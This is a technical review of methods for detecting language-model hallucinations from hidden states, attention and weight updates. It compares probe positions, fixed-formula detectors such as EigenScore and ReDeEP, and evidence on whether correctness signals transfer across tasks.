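Experiments that change a model's hidden states suggest why information collects around the end of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. In the prompt, a line break followed the answer, and the model gave its rating a little later.

They first added a vector associated with high or low confidence to the hidden state at a single token. Adding it at the line break shifted the model's rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the colon just before the rating had the most effect in layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the last token of the answer also shifted the rating, but adding it at the first token of the answer or the token before that had no effect.

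In a second experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the vectors for the answer tokens with averages from other questions, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest rating. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in one layer, brought back part of the confidence. Restoring the hidden state at the next token instead had almost no effect. They concluded that the model gathers information from the answer tokens, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when giving a rating.

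This would help explain why probes do better at the last answer token than at the first, and about as well at the token after it. However, the experiments concern the model's stated confidence, which only moderately predicts correctness (AUROC 0.71 for Gemma's ratings).

An earlier comparison found that probes were much more accurate after the answer than before it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, gave Llama-2-7B passages that contradicted facts it had learned in training. They labelled a case a hallucination if the model preferred its learned answer to the one in the passage. Before the answer, probes did much better than chance but made many errors. With the answer added to the input, accuracy rose above 90% in most layers.

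That second test was easier than detecting ordinary errors. Simhi and colleagues added the passage's answer in every supported case and the learned answer in every hallucinated one, so a probe only had to detect whether the answer matched the passage. They also found that the best position for detecting hallucinations isn't necessarily the best for preventing them. When they added vectors to the model's internal activity to make the model follow the passage, vectors computed before the answer worked better than ones computed after it.

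The start of a longer unsupported passage may be its most informative part. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) used RAGTruth responses in which annotators had marked the unsupported words. The median marked passage was six to eight tokens long. The AUROC for telling a passage's first token from ordinary tokens was almost 0.8, while for later tokens it was only slightly above 0.5. The pattern held for Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, though the first token's score varied a lot between responses.

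Snel and Oh measured the uncertainty in the model's output, not its hidden states. A model may be unsure which name to invent, but once it has written the first half of a name, the second half is easy to predict. This is compatible with the finding that probes work best on the last token of an exact answer. Output uncertainty describes the choice the model faced before it wrote a token, whereas the hidden state at the end of an answer can contain information from the whole answer. Snel and Oh suggest that hidden states might show an even stronger first-token effect, but they didn't test this.

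### After the answer

Text that follows the answer can make the signal harder to detect. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* found that, for Mistral's chat version on TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question did better than one at the last generated token, even though the probe at the end of the question had no access to the generated answer.

Wang and colleagues traced this problem to what models write after answering. They let models generate up to 30 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B often continued to the limit. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, it answered no, then said that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes. In other cases it changed the subject or repeated itself. The hidden state at the last token therefore reflects this extra text as well as the answer.

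Their remedy, first-sentence truncation, places the probe at the end of the first sentence. A simple program finds the first full stop that isn't part of an abbreviation, a decimal number or someone's initials. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, truncation raised Llama's AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875 and Mistral's from 0.853 to 0.869. Mistral gained less because it usually stopped soon after its first sentence. A detector based only on output probabilities also improved for Llama, from 0.58 to 0.76, so the extra text didn't only hurt probes.

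A better prompt might provide some of the same benefit as truncation. In early runs of the Hindi and English study, all three chat models rambled when given plain text instead of their usual chat format, and using that format fixed the problem. Truncation would also be a poor choice for step-by-step reasoning, where the answer usually comes at the end.

### The cost of finding the answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* located the exact answer in an open-ended response by first searching for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, the paper used Mistral's chat version to copy out the short answer, allowing up to five tries, and dropped the question if they all failed. A user has no reference answer, so a model would have to extract the answer from every response. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the four models could extract the answer from their own text 95% to 99% of the time.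 This makes the method feasible for short factual questions, but running a language model again takes far more compute than running a probe.

The search also finds most correct answers by matching the reference, but most wrong ones by prompting a model. If the two methods tend to select slightly different tokens, a probe could learn to recognise the method instead of the error. Kirin found a similar flaw in a test on school mathematics. If the correct number appeared before the final-answer line, the test cut the solution at that number's first appearance, so the amount of text the probe received depended on the label it had to predict.

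This flaw can't explain all the benefit of using the exact answer. Film reviews have only two possible labels, so fixed rules could locate the answer whether it was correct or wrong. On that dataset, the score for Llama's chat version still rose from 0.81 to 0.96 when the exact answer was used.

Many tasks, such as writing a summary or an essay, have no single short answer to probe. For summaries, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* suggests probing the most important names and other entities. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) presents a method that learns which tokens matter, using only a label for each whole response. The method scores every token, trains the detector on the few highest-scoring tokens in each correct or wrong response, and encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar scores. Other detectors use attention to combine all the tokens.

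### Moving a trained probe to another token

Most of these comparisons train a new probe at each position, so they show where information about correctness is available. However, a probe trained at one token may give meaningless results at another. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) applied probes trained on the last token of a statement to earlier tokens. The probes confidently labelled words such as "the" and "of" as true or false before the statement had made any claim.

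Changing the token but not its position seems to matter much less. Poulis and colleagues asked a model whether a statement was correct and ended the prompt with either a colon or a full stop. Probes trained on the two versions had very similar directions, especially in later layers.

Counting tokens from the end can also put a probe in the wrong place when the model changes. Chat models add formatting tokens to mark whose turn it is, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that Llama uses more of them than Gemma before a reply, so the third token from the end of the prompt can have a different role in each model. To compare models fairly, researchers need to define the position by its role, such as the last token of the user's question.

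## Detectors that apply a fixed formula to internal activity

Some detectors compute a quantity from the model's internal activity, then compare it with a cut-off or pass it to a classifier. Researchers choose this quantity in advance, using a theory of how hallucinations arise, instead of letting a probe learn which parts of a hidden state matter. If the theory held for every task, such a detector should transfer well and depend less on particular layers and tokens.

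### Spread between sampled answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed EigenScore, which relies on models giving similar answers when they know the answer and varied ones when they are guessing. They sample ten answers to each question and take one hidden state from each, at the answer's last token in the middle layer. After subtracting from each vector the average of its own numbers, they put the dot products of all pairs of vectors into a matrix C. The score is

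E = (1/K) log det(C + αI) = (1/K)(log λ₁ + … + log λ_K)

Here K is the number of answers, I is the identity matrix and α is 0.001. The eigenvalues λ of C + αI measure how far the vectors spread in K perpendicular directions. If two answers have identical vectors of length 1, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and E is about −3.1. If the two vectors are perpendicular instead, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and E is about 0.

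The formula should fail on common misconceptions, because a model that has learned one may repeat it in all ten answers. It should also fail on open-ended requests, where good answers differ. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the first problem by capping the highest and lowest 0.2% of values in the second-to-last layer. They counted an answer as correct if a separate model rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.9. For LLaMA-7B, capping raised AUROC from 0.793 to 0.804 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, and from 0.759 to 0.765 on Natural Questions, which the model answered from memory. These gains are small and don't show how many repeated errors capping caught.

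EigenScore still depends on where it takes the hidden states. Chen and colleagues found that early and final layers did much worse than middle ones, and that using the last token worked better than averaging over tokens. In tests by Wang and colleagues, EigenScore averaged 0.550 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.714 on Mistral-7B-Instruct across five question-answering datasets. When they cut each response to its first sentence, the averages rose to 0.776 and 0.740, so most of EigenScore's apparent weakness on Llama came from the text the model wrote after answering. They also found that the middle layer often did much worse than the best one.

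### Attention to a source document

Each layer contains attention heads. For each new token, a head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1, and draws information from them in proportion. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, proposed that models invent details when they attend too much to their own words and too little to the source. For every head, they compute

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(generated))

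where A(source) is the average weight on a source token and A(generated) is the average weight on a token the model has already generated.

Because these are averages per token, the ratio also depends on length. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on a 500-token article and 40% on the summary so far. The ratio is 0.06 when the summary has 20 tokens and 0.23 when it has 100, even though the split of attention is the same. A classifier could therefore partly learn a passage's position in the summary.

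Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, each of which gives one ratio per token. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratios over a passage and trained a logistic regression classifier on the averages to predict whether the source supported the passage, using labels from GPT-4o. They then trained the classifier on one task and tested it on another, in both directions between document question answering and news summarisation. The table compares its AUROC on the new task with that of a probe on layer 28.

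| Training task → test task | Passages | Lookback ratios | Hidden states, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | Marked in advance | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Summaries → questions | Marked in advance | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Questions → summaries | Eight-token windows | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries → questions | Eight-token windows | 0.660 | 0.588 |

With marked passages, neither method was consistently better. The ratios were clearly better with eight-token windows, which are more realistic because users don't know in advance where the unsupported passages are. But even the ratios scored about 0.2 lower than on the training task (0.871 and 0.853).

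The trained classifier also contradicts the simplest version of the theory, because for some heads, more attention to the source went with unsupported text. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the output consistent with itself. Using only the 100 heads with the most positive weights lowered the transfer scores to 0.754 and 0.744, so the classifier needs both kinds of head, and labelled data to tell them apart. Layers 13 to 20 were the most useful, but no group of four layers performed as well as all 32 together.

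The ratio has no clear meaning for a trivia question with no source document. *LEMON* (2026), which trains a detector on attention maps, defines the ratio with the whole prompt in place of the source. The ratio can then be computed, but attention to the words of a question doesn't show whether the model can answer it correctly. At the first generated token there is no earlier output to attend to, so the ratio is 1 for every head and gives no information about a one-token answer.

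### Use of the source and of stored knowledge

Attention shows which tokens a head draws on, but not whether the information from them reaches the output. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for systems that retrieve a document and answer from it. The method tries to measure both whether that information reaches the output and how much facts learned in training influence the answer.

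The first measure is a context score for each head. They take the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention, and average those tokens' final-layer hidden states to get a vector e. If x is the final-layer hidden state of the current token, then

context score = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The second is a stored-knowledge score for each layer's feed-forward network, which seems to hold much of what a model learned in training. Using the model's own output step, they convert the hidden states just before and just after the network into probabilities for the next token, P and Q. They compare these with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

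JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over all possible tokens. The divergence is 0 if the network leaves the probabilities unchanged, and grows as it changes them more. The hallucination score for a token is

H = α × (sum of stored-knowledge scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

ReDeEP averages H over the response. The sums in H include only selected late feed-forward networks and selected attention heads, most of which copy information from earlier tokens.

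On RAGTruth, 1,006 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads had higher average context scores for supported responses than for unsupported ones. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model's heads more often attend to information that the model then loses than fail to attend to it. The lookback ratio could miss the first kind of error because it measures only attention.

The method requires the document to be accurate and relevant, as Sun and colleagues state. It should fail on questions the model can answer correctly only from stored knowledge. If the document is wrong, a high score may flag a factually correct answer.

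On RAGTruth, ReDeEP scored 0.733 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.605 for EigenScore and 0.704 for SAPLMA, the early hidden-state probe. A second version of ReDeEP compares chunks of text instead of single tokens. For Llama-3-8B, the token version did better on RAGTruth (0.752 against 0.729), but the chunk version did better on Dolly, another collection of document-based tasks (0.735 against 0.670). Performance also depends on the settings. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that ReDeEP did no better than chance on Dolly with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

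*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) suggests that the stored-knowledge score from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model is less informative when other models wrote the text. It also notes that ReDeEP has to keep the full attention maps, which need four times as much memory when the text is twice as long.

### How each layer updates the hidden state

The ICR score applies a similar distinction to every layer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, write a layer's change to a token's hidden state as

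Δx = a + m

where a comes from attention and m from the feed-forward network. Comparing the sizes of a and m directly would be misleading, because the network computes m partly from a and may simply reinforce it.

The ICR Probe measures how far Δx, a layer's update to the hidden state, points along the hidden state of each token in the text, and converts the results into a probability distribution. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this distribution and the attention weights, averaged over heads, for the 20 tokens with the most attention. The ICR Probe paper interprets a low score as an update driven by attention and a high score as one driven by the feed-forward network. The probe averages the scores over tokens and passes the resulting number for each layer to a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters.

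This can work only if correct and wrong answers involve different patterns of updates. It should fail when a model has learned a falsehood in training and recalls it the same way it recalls a fact. The pattern that separates correct from wrong answers may also differ depending on whether the model finds the answer in a passage or remembers it.

The transfer results fit that second concern. With labels based on the datasets' annotations, the probe for Llama-3-8B scored 0.763 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. It scored only 0.566 when moved from SQuAD to TriviaQA, and 0.593 when moved to TriviaQA from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. (The paper's text puts all these scores above 0.6.) Transfer was better for Gemma-2-9B, where every score was at least 0.66. Scores on that model fell by an average of 8.6% on new datasets, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA.

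Zhang, Hu and colleagues say their method removes the need to select layers and tokens, but the useful information is still concentrated in certain layers. The best single layer was 11 for Qwen2.5, 10 for Llama-3 and 21 for Gemma-2. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma-2 after removing about a third of its 42 layers.

| Layers used | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
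| Without early layers | 0.783 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.789 |
| Without middle layers | 0.777 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.720 |
| Without deep layers | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.766 |

Removing the middle layers cost the most on three datasets, but on HaluEval the deep layers mattered more.

The probe's reliability also varies by token. Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied it to single tokens in three example answers and found it reliable only on the tokens that determined the answer. In the wrong answer "The Vietnam War draft", it gave "Vietnam" a 19% chance of being correct but "The" a 98% chance. Averaging over tokens removes the need to find the important ones, but mixes their signal with noise from the others.

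### The weight changes an answer would cause

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *AURORA*, measure changes to the model's weights instead of its hidden states. They propose that a wrong answer conflicts with what the model has learned, so that training on it would disturb the weights in a distinctive way. For each question and answer, they compute the training step that would make the answer more likely:

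G = W − γ δW

W is a matrix of the model's weights, δW is the gradient, γ sets the step size and G is the matrix that would result from the step. The method saves computation by calculating δW with LoRA, which represents changes to a large matrix with two much smaller ones.

They summarise the difference between W and G in two ways. The first is skewness. If cᵢ is the cosine of the angle between row i of W and the same row of G, and these cosines have mean μ and standard deviation s, then

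skewness = average of ((cᵢ − μ)/s)³

This is far from zero when a few rows turn much more than the rest. They make the same calculation for columns.

The second feature is the rotation ratio. The method approximates W as USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are W's main output and input directions and S is a diagonal matrix. It then computes T = UᵀGV, which is diagonal if the training step only stretches W along its existing directions. The rotation ratio is the size of the off-diagonal part of T divided by the size of T, times a constant. A neural network classifies the answer using these features from many weight matrices.

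The theory should fail for a misconception that appeared often in the training data, since the false answer already fits the weights. It should also fail for correct information that is new to the model, such as a recent event described in a document.

On a set of mathematical reasoning problems, AURORA scored 0.793 with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and 0.766 with Qwen3.5-9B. On errors in describing images, the results depended on the type of error:

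| Type of error | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Qwen3.5-9B, late layers | Qwen3.5-9B, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.844 | 0.791 | 0.790 |
| Attributes | 0.814 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| Spatial relationships | 0.828 | 0.680 | 0.704 |
| Events | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.985 |

The features work beyond text questions. But the paper doesn't give the metric or the training data for these tests, so the tests don't show that a detector trained on trivia would work on mathematics or images.

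The tests across question-answering datasets are clearer. They use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct answers and the accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing scores 0.5. With Llama-3-8B, a detector trained on HaluEval scored 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.654 on SQuAD, but one trained on HotpotQA scored 0.563 on HaluEval. AURORA had a higher average than HARP, which reads a selected part of the hidden state, in 14 of 16 comparisons, though those averages include the dataset used for training.

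Layer depth also affects these detectors. For Llama-3-8B, features from the feed-forward networks of late layers averaged 0.765 across the four datasets, compared with 0.673 for early layers.

### What happens to the choice of layers and tokens

A designed formula moves much of the dependence on layers and tokens into other choices. The table lists the main ones.

| Detector | Layers | Tokens | Other choices |
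|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | The middle layer | The last token of each answer | Number of samples, temperature, capping |
| Lookback Lens | All, with learned weights | An average over a passage | What counts as the source, how to divide the text |
| ReDeEP | Selected heads and late feed-forward networks | An average over tokens or chunks | α, β, share of attended tokens |
| ICR Probe | All, with learned weights | An average over the answer | Number of attended tokens |
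| AURORA | Late layers or all | The whole answer | Number of directions, scaling, classifier size |

This can still be an improvement, as the lookback ratio beat hidden states on unmarked text and the ICR Probe lost somewhat less than SAPLMA on new datasets. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including code, tool use and mathematics. But the same name can cover quite different detectors. The version of EigenScore in *OpenHalDet* averages over tokens and uses the last layer by default, and both choices did worse in Chen and colleagues' tests. Across the benchmark, Li, Fang and colleagues found that how well detectors worked depended on the task and the model, and that access to internal activity raised the best scores but did not reliably bring gains.

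Researchers can also choose settings after seeing the results, as they can with layers. *D-Score* (2026), which applies a formula to the spread of hidden activations, reports results from the best-performing layer for each model. For AURORA, Zhang, Zhang and Zheng varied the number of directions kept in U and V from 8 to 512. Accuracy on the training dataset stayed between 0.968 and 0.971, while the average across the four test sets varied more. That average peaked at 128 directions, the number they adopted. A user with labels only for the training dataset would have had little basis for choosing 128.

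## The view that each kind of task has its own correctness signal

The detectors in the previous section rely less on a single layer or token, yet many still lose accuracy on new datasets. One explanation is that language models have no general signal of correctness. On this view, a wrong date, a wrong sum and an unsupported summary produce unrelated patterns in a model's hidden states, so a probe trained on one kind of error can't detect the others. If that is right, a better choice of layer or token won't make probes transfer, and users will need labelled answers for every kind of task.

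### An early failure to transfer

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on three tasks in which Llama-2-13B had to stick to a source. It summarised news articles, replied in a conversation using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each response. A response counted as a hallucination if at least two annotators marked the same word.

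The study measured F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that the probe flags. F1 depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. If 70% of responses are hallucinations, flagging everything scores 0.82. The table therefore includes the score for random guessing at the flagging rate that gives the highest F1.

| Test task | Trained on summaries | Trained on dialogue | Trained on restaurants | Trained on both other tasks | Guessing |
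|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

CH-Wang and colleagues describe these results as a lack of transfer. That is accurate for the restaurant task, where the best transferred probe did no better than guessing, and mostly accurate for dialogue. But on summaries, probes trained on other tasks did almost as well as one trained on summaries.

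The F1 score of 0.06 means the probe missed more than 90% of the hallucinations in restaurant descriptions. It may have ranked the descriptions badly, or its cut-off may have been wrong for the new task. Only 28% of the summaries it was trained on contained hallucinations, compared with 54% of the restaurant descriptions. F1 doesn't distinguish between these problems, which is one reason later studies use AUROC.

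CH-Wang and colleagues suggested two explanations. Each probe might have overfitted to confounders in its own task or dataset, in which case training on many tasks could reveal a consistent signal. Or there might be no consistent signal across tasks. Training on two tasks instead of one hardly helped, but two tasks are too few to show which explanation is right.

Another experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues shows that transfer can fail even when the task stays the same. They tested the probes on hallucinations that people had created by editing the responses or the source facts. The probe trained on Llama's own summaries scored 0.17 on edited summaries, compared with 0.86 for a probe trained on edited ones. They suggest that different annotation instructions may be the cause. On the other two tasks, the same difference in training data lowered the score by only about 0.05.

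### Transfer between tasks that need similar skills

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* tested transfer between all ten of its datasets. For each test dataset, the researchers trained probes on the other datasets, using the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset. They also counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. Both choices can make transfer look better than it would be in practice, because a user with no labels for the new task couldn't pick the best layer and token or know that the ranking was reversed.

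Most of the resulting scores were above 0.5, but the transferred probes rarely beat a much simpler detector, the lowest output score that the model gave to any token of the exact answer. Because this detector needs no training, matching it is not strong evidence that the probes learned a general signal. The table shows the simple detector's AUROC for the chat version of Mistral-7B, next to that of a probe trained on the same dataset.

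| Dataset | Task | Probe trained on the same dataset | Lowest output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Movies | Film casts | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA with passages | Reading | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions with passages | Reading | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Winobias | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.92 | 0.53 |
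| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Math | Word problems | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The exceptions fell into two groups. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which all require recalling facts, and among Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI, which require common-sense reasoning. The paper concludes that models have many "skill-specific" signals instead of a universal one.

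The comparison with output scores shows that most of the transfer could come from the model's confidence in its answer, which is also visible in the output. But confidence may be a signal that tasks share. The result therefore counts against a universal correctness signal beyond confidence, but doesn't show that the tasks have nothing in common.

Probes that use only the hidden states from the question show a similar divide. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their trivia-trained probes predicted success on other factual datasets but did poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning. Since these probes don't use hidden states from the answer, its format can't have directly caused the poor results.

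*Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests why the signals might differ. It reduced questions to their names and nouns and tested how well those words alone predicted whether a model would answer correctly. For factual questions, they kept much of the full question's predictive power, which suggests that success depends largely on how familiar the model is with the things named. For GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, success depended on the structure of the problem, which is lost when only names and nouns remain. A probe that had learned to detect familiar names would be little help there. However, familiarity also explained much of the performance on MATH, another mathematics dataset, so the divide is not simply between facts and mathematics.

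This view predicts that probes will transfer between similar tasks, so such transfer doesn't refute it. Bhandari and colleagues found that their TriviaQA probes did better than chance on HaluEval and PopQA, and concluded that a transferable signal exists. But all three datasets test factual recall, so the result rules out that every dataset has its own signal, but not that each kind of task does.

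### The angles between probe directions

Azizian and colleagues made the most detailed case for separate signals by comparing the probes themselves. Their seven datasets cover general questions (Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) and harder mathematical word problems (GSM8K). The main results are for linear probes on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, at the token that ends the output. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini, for the second-to-last token, and for a layer three-quarters of the way through each model.

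Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but poorly to and from biology (BioASQ) and mathematics. This fits the idea of task-specific signals, but it isn't obvious what counts as a kind of task. Answering a biology question also requires knowing facts, so if tasks were grouped by skill, BioASQ might belong with the trivia questions.

To find out why transfer failed, Azizian and colleagues computed the cosine between each pair of probe directions, which is 1 for directions that match and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most cosines were below 0.5, but the cosine between the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, was above 0.7. Across all combinations of training and test dataset, a higher cosine went with a smaller loss of AUROC (r = 0.59).

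They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. These probes did as well as the ordinary ones, and their nonzero weights show which of the 3,584 numbers in a hidden state each probe uses. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of these numbers, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes shared more than 30%.

Finally, they mapped the hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The answers clustered by task, and correct and wrong answers differed little by comparison. This is weaker evidence, because correctness can change the hidden state in the same direction in two clusters even when they are far apart.

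### How the angle affects transfer

A simple model shows why the angle should matter. Suppose the hidden states for a new task form two round clouds, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. Each has spread σ in every direction, and their centres are a distance dσ apart.

A linear probe measures only how far a hidden state lies along the probe direction. If that direction is at an angle θ to the line between the centres, the centres are dσ cos θ apart along it, while the spread is still σ. The probe can therefore use a separation of d cos θ, in units of σ.

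The score of a random wrong answer minus that of a random correct one has an average of dσ cos θ and a standard deviation of √2 σ. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so if the scores follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(d cos θ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. When the noise is equal in all directions, the best probe for each task points along the line between that task's own centres. The angle θ is then also the angle between the old probe and the best probe for the new task. The table gives the result for d = 2.

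| Cosine | Angle | AUROC on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.56 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 0.24 |

So a new task can have a strong signal of its own while a probe trained on another task does no better than chance on it. But a cosine just below 0.5 still allows useful transfer. It is also far above the average absolute cosine between two random directions in a space of this size, which is about 0.013. The title of Azizian and colleagues' paper calls the directions orthogonal, meaning perpendicular, which overstates the result for pairs with cosines of 0.3 or 0.4.

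*LLMs Know More Than They Show* found an unexplained asymmetry in transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics. In the model above, only a difference in d can produce an asymmetry, because the cosine between two directions is the same both ways. Probes trained on those datasets score 0.85 and 0.92, which implies values of d of about 1.5 and 2.0. With a cosine of 0.5, transfer would score 0.76 from trivia to mathematics and 0.70 in the other direction. A much larger gap would need another explanation.

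A cut-off chosen on one task can also fail on another. Suppose a probe's scores average 1 for wrong answers and −1 for correct ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 0. If a different style of question adds 3 to every score, the AUROC stays at 0.92, but the probe flags 98% of correct answers as wrong.

Azizian and colleagues tested this kind of cut-off by training probes on six datasets and using them to decide which answers to accept on a seventh. With the usual cut-off, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but in a fifth of the tests they accepted at least 69%. The researchers then tried conformal prediction, which uses extra labelled answers to set a cut-off that should keep this rate below a chosen limit, here 30%. A standard version lowered the average to 25%, but the rate was still at least 47% in a fifth of the tests. A stricter version designed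 for several tasks accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of correct ones.

### Training on a mixture of tasks

If the failures came from confounders in individual datasets, training on several datasets should help, because a confounder in one might be absent from the others. Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. For every test dataset, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on that dataset.

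The researchers also tested a more complex probe, a mixture of 16 small neural networks with a component that learned which of them to use for each answer. Trained on the same six datasets, it only matched the linear probe, even when they chose its settings using the test task. This makes it unlikely that the linear probe was simply too inflexible. Other researchers have had more success with larger mixtures of datasets, so this result may not hold for every collection of tasks.

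The researchers also tested whether the direction for the seventh task could be built from the other six. They fixed the six probe directions and used labelled answers from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of them. This also did worse than an ordinary probe trained on the seventh task, so at least part of that task's direction lies outside the span of the other six. To show that the whole direction lies outside it, the weighted sum would have to score near chance.

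Their last experiment fits less well with separate signals. A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse on each than a probe trained on that dataset alone. Adding the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well as the single probe. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes' directions are nearly perpendicular, since overlapping directions would interfere when added. But overlapping directions with positive cosines would mostly reinforce each other.

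The simple model gives a rough check. If the seven directions were perpendicular, their sum would have a cosine of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with each of them. With d = 2, the combined probe would then score 0.70 on each task instead of 0.92. If every pair of directions had a cosine of 0.4, it would score 0.84. The small loss in the experiment therefore suggests either that the directions overlap or that the noise isn't equal in all directions. For example, answers to one task might vary little along the direction that matters for another, so adding that second direction would do little harm.

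### Other reasons why probes might differ

A correlation of 0.59 leaves about 65% of the variation in transfer unexplained, though Azizian and colleagues describe the low cosines as the cause of poor transfer. The 42 combinations of training and test dataset are also weaker evidence than 42 independent results would be, because they come from only seven datasets and seven probes.

The choice of layers may matter too, as it did when Poulis and colleagues tested probes on negated statements. Azizian and colleagues tested only the last layer and the layer three-quarters of the way through the model, so probes might transfer better at other layers.

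The small overlap between sparse probes could partly reflect redundancy. When several numbers in a hidden state carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small differences in the training data can change which one it picks. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found evidence of this in the paired-example setting. It split each dataset into five parts, trained five sparse probes, leaving out a different part each time, and listed the 20 numbers with the largest weights in each probe. Only four numbers appeared in all five lists, even though any two training sets shared three-quarters of their data.

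The same paper found that 100 randomly chosen numbers gave an AUROC of 0.840, so the information is widely spread. Appearing in all five lists is a stricter test than appearing in two, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Azizian and colleagues' 15%. But they show that the 15% needs a baseline, such as the overlap between two sparse probes trained on separate halves of one dataset.

Cosines between ordinary probes have a related problem, because a probe's direction depends on noise in the hidden states as well as on the effect of correctness. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* separated the two by computing the mean-shift direction, the difference between the average hidden states of wrong and correct answers. The table gives its results, averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets (TruthfulQA and two sets of conversations).

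| What the probe could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean-shift direction only | 0.834 |
| That direction and four others | 0.891 |
| The full hidden state, without a penalty on large weights | 0.928 |
| The full hidden state, with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Everything except the mean-shift direction | 0.499 |

The other directions are useless by themselves but raise the score by 0.118, which can happen if they help remove variation unrelated to correctness. For example, suppose the first number in a hidden state is higher for wrong answers but also varies with the topic, while the second varies with the topic in the same way and has nothing to do with correctness. The first alone is a mediocre detector and the second is useless, but subtracting the second from the first removes the effect of the topic and leaves a much better detector. Consistent with this, a method that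 estimates how the numbers vary together scored 0.920, closing 73% of the gap.

Removing the mean-shift direction leaves correct and wrong answers with the same average in every remaining direction, so logistic regression has nothing to separate them by. The fall to 0.499 is therefore almost guaranteed for a linear probe and doesn't show that only one direction matters.

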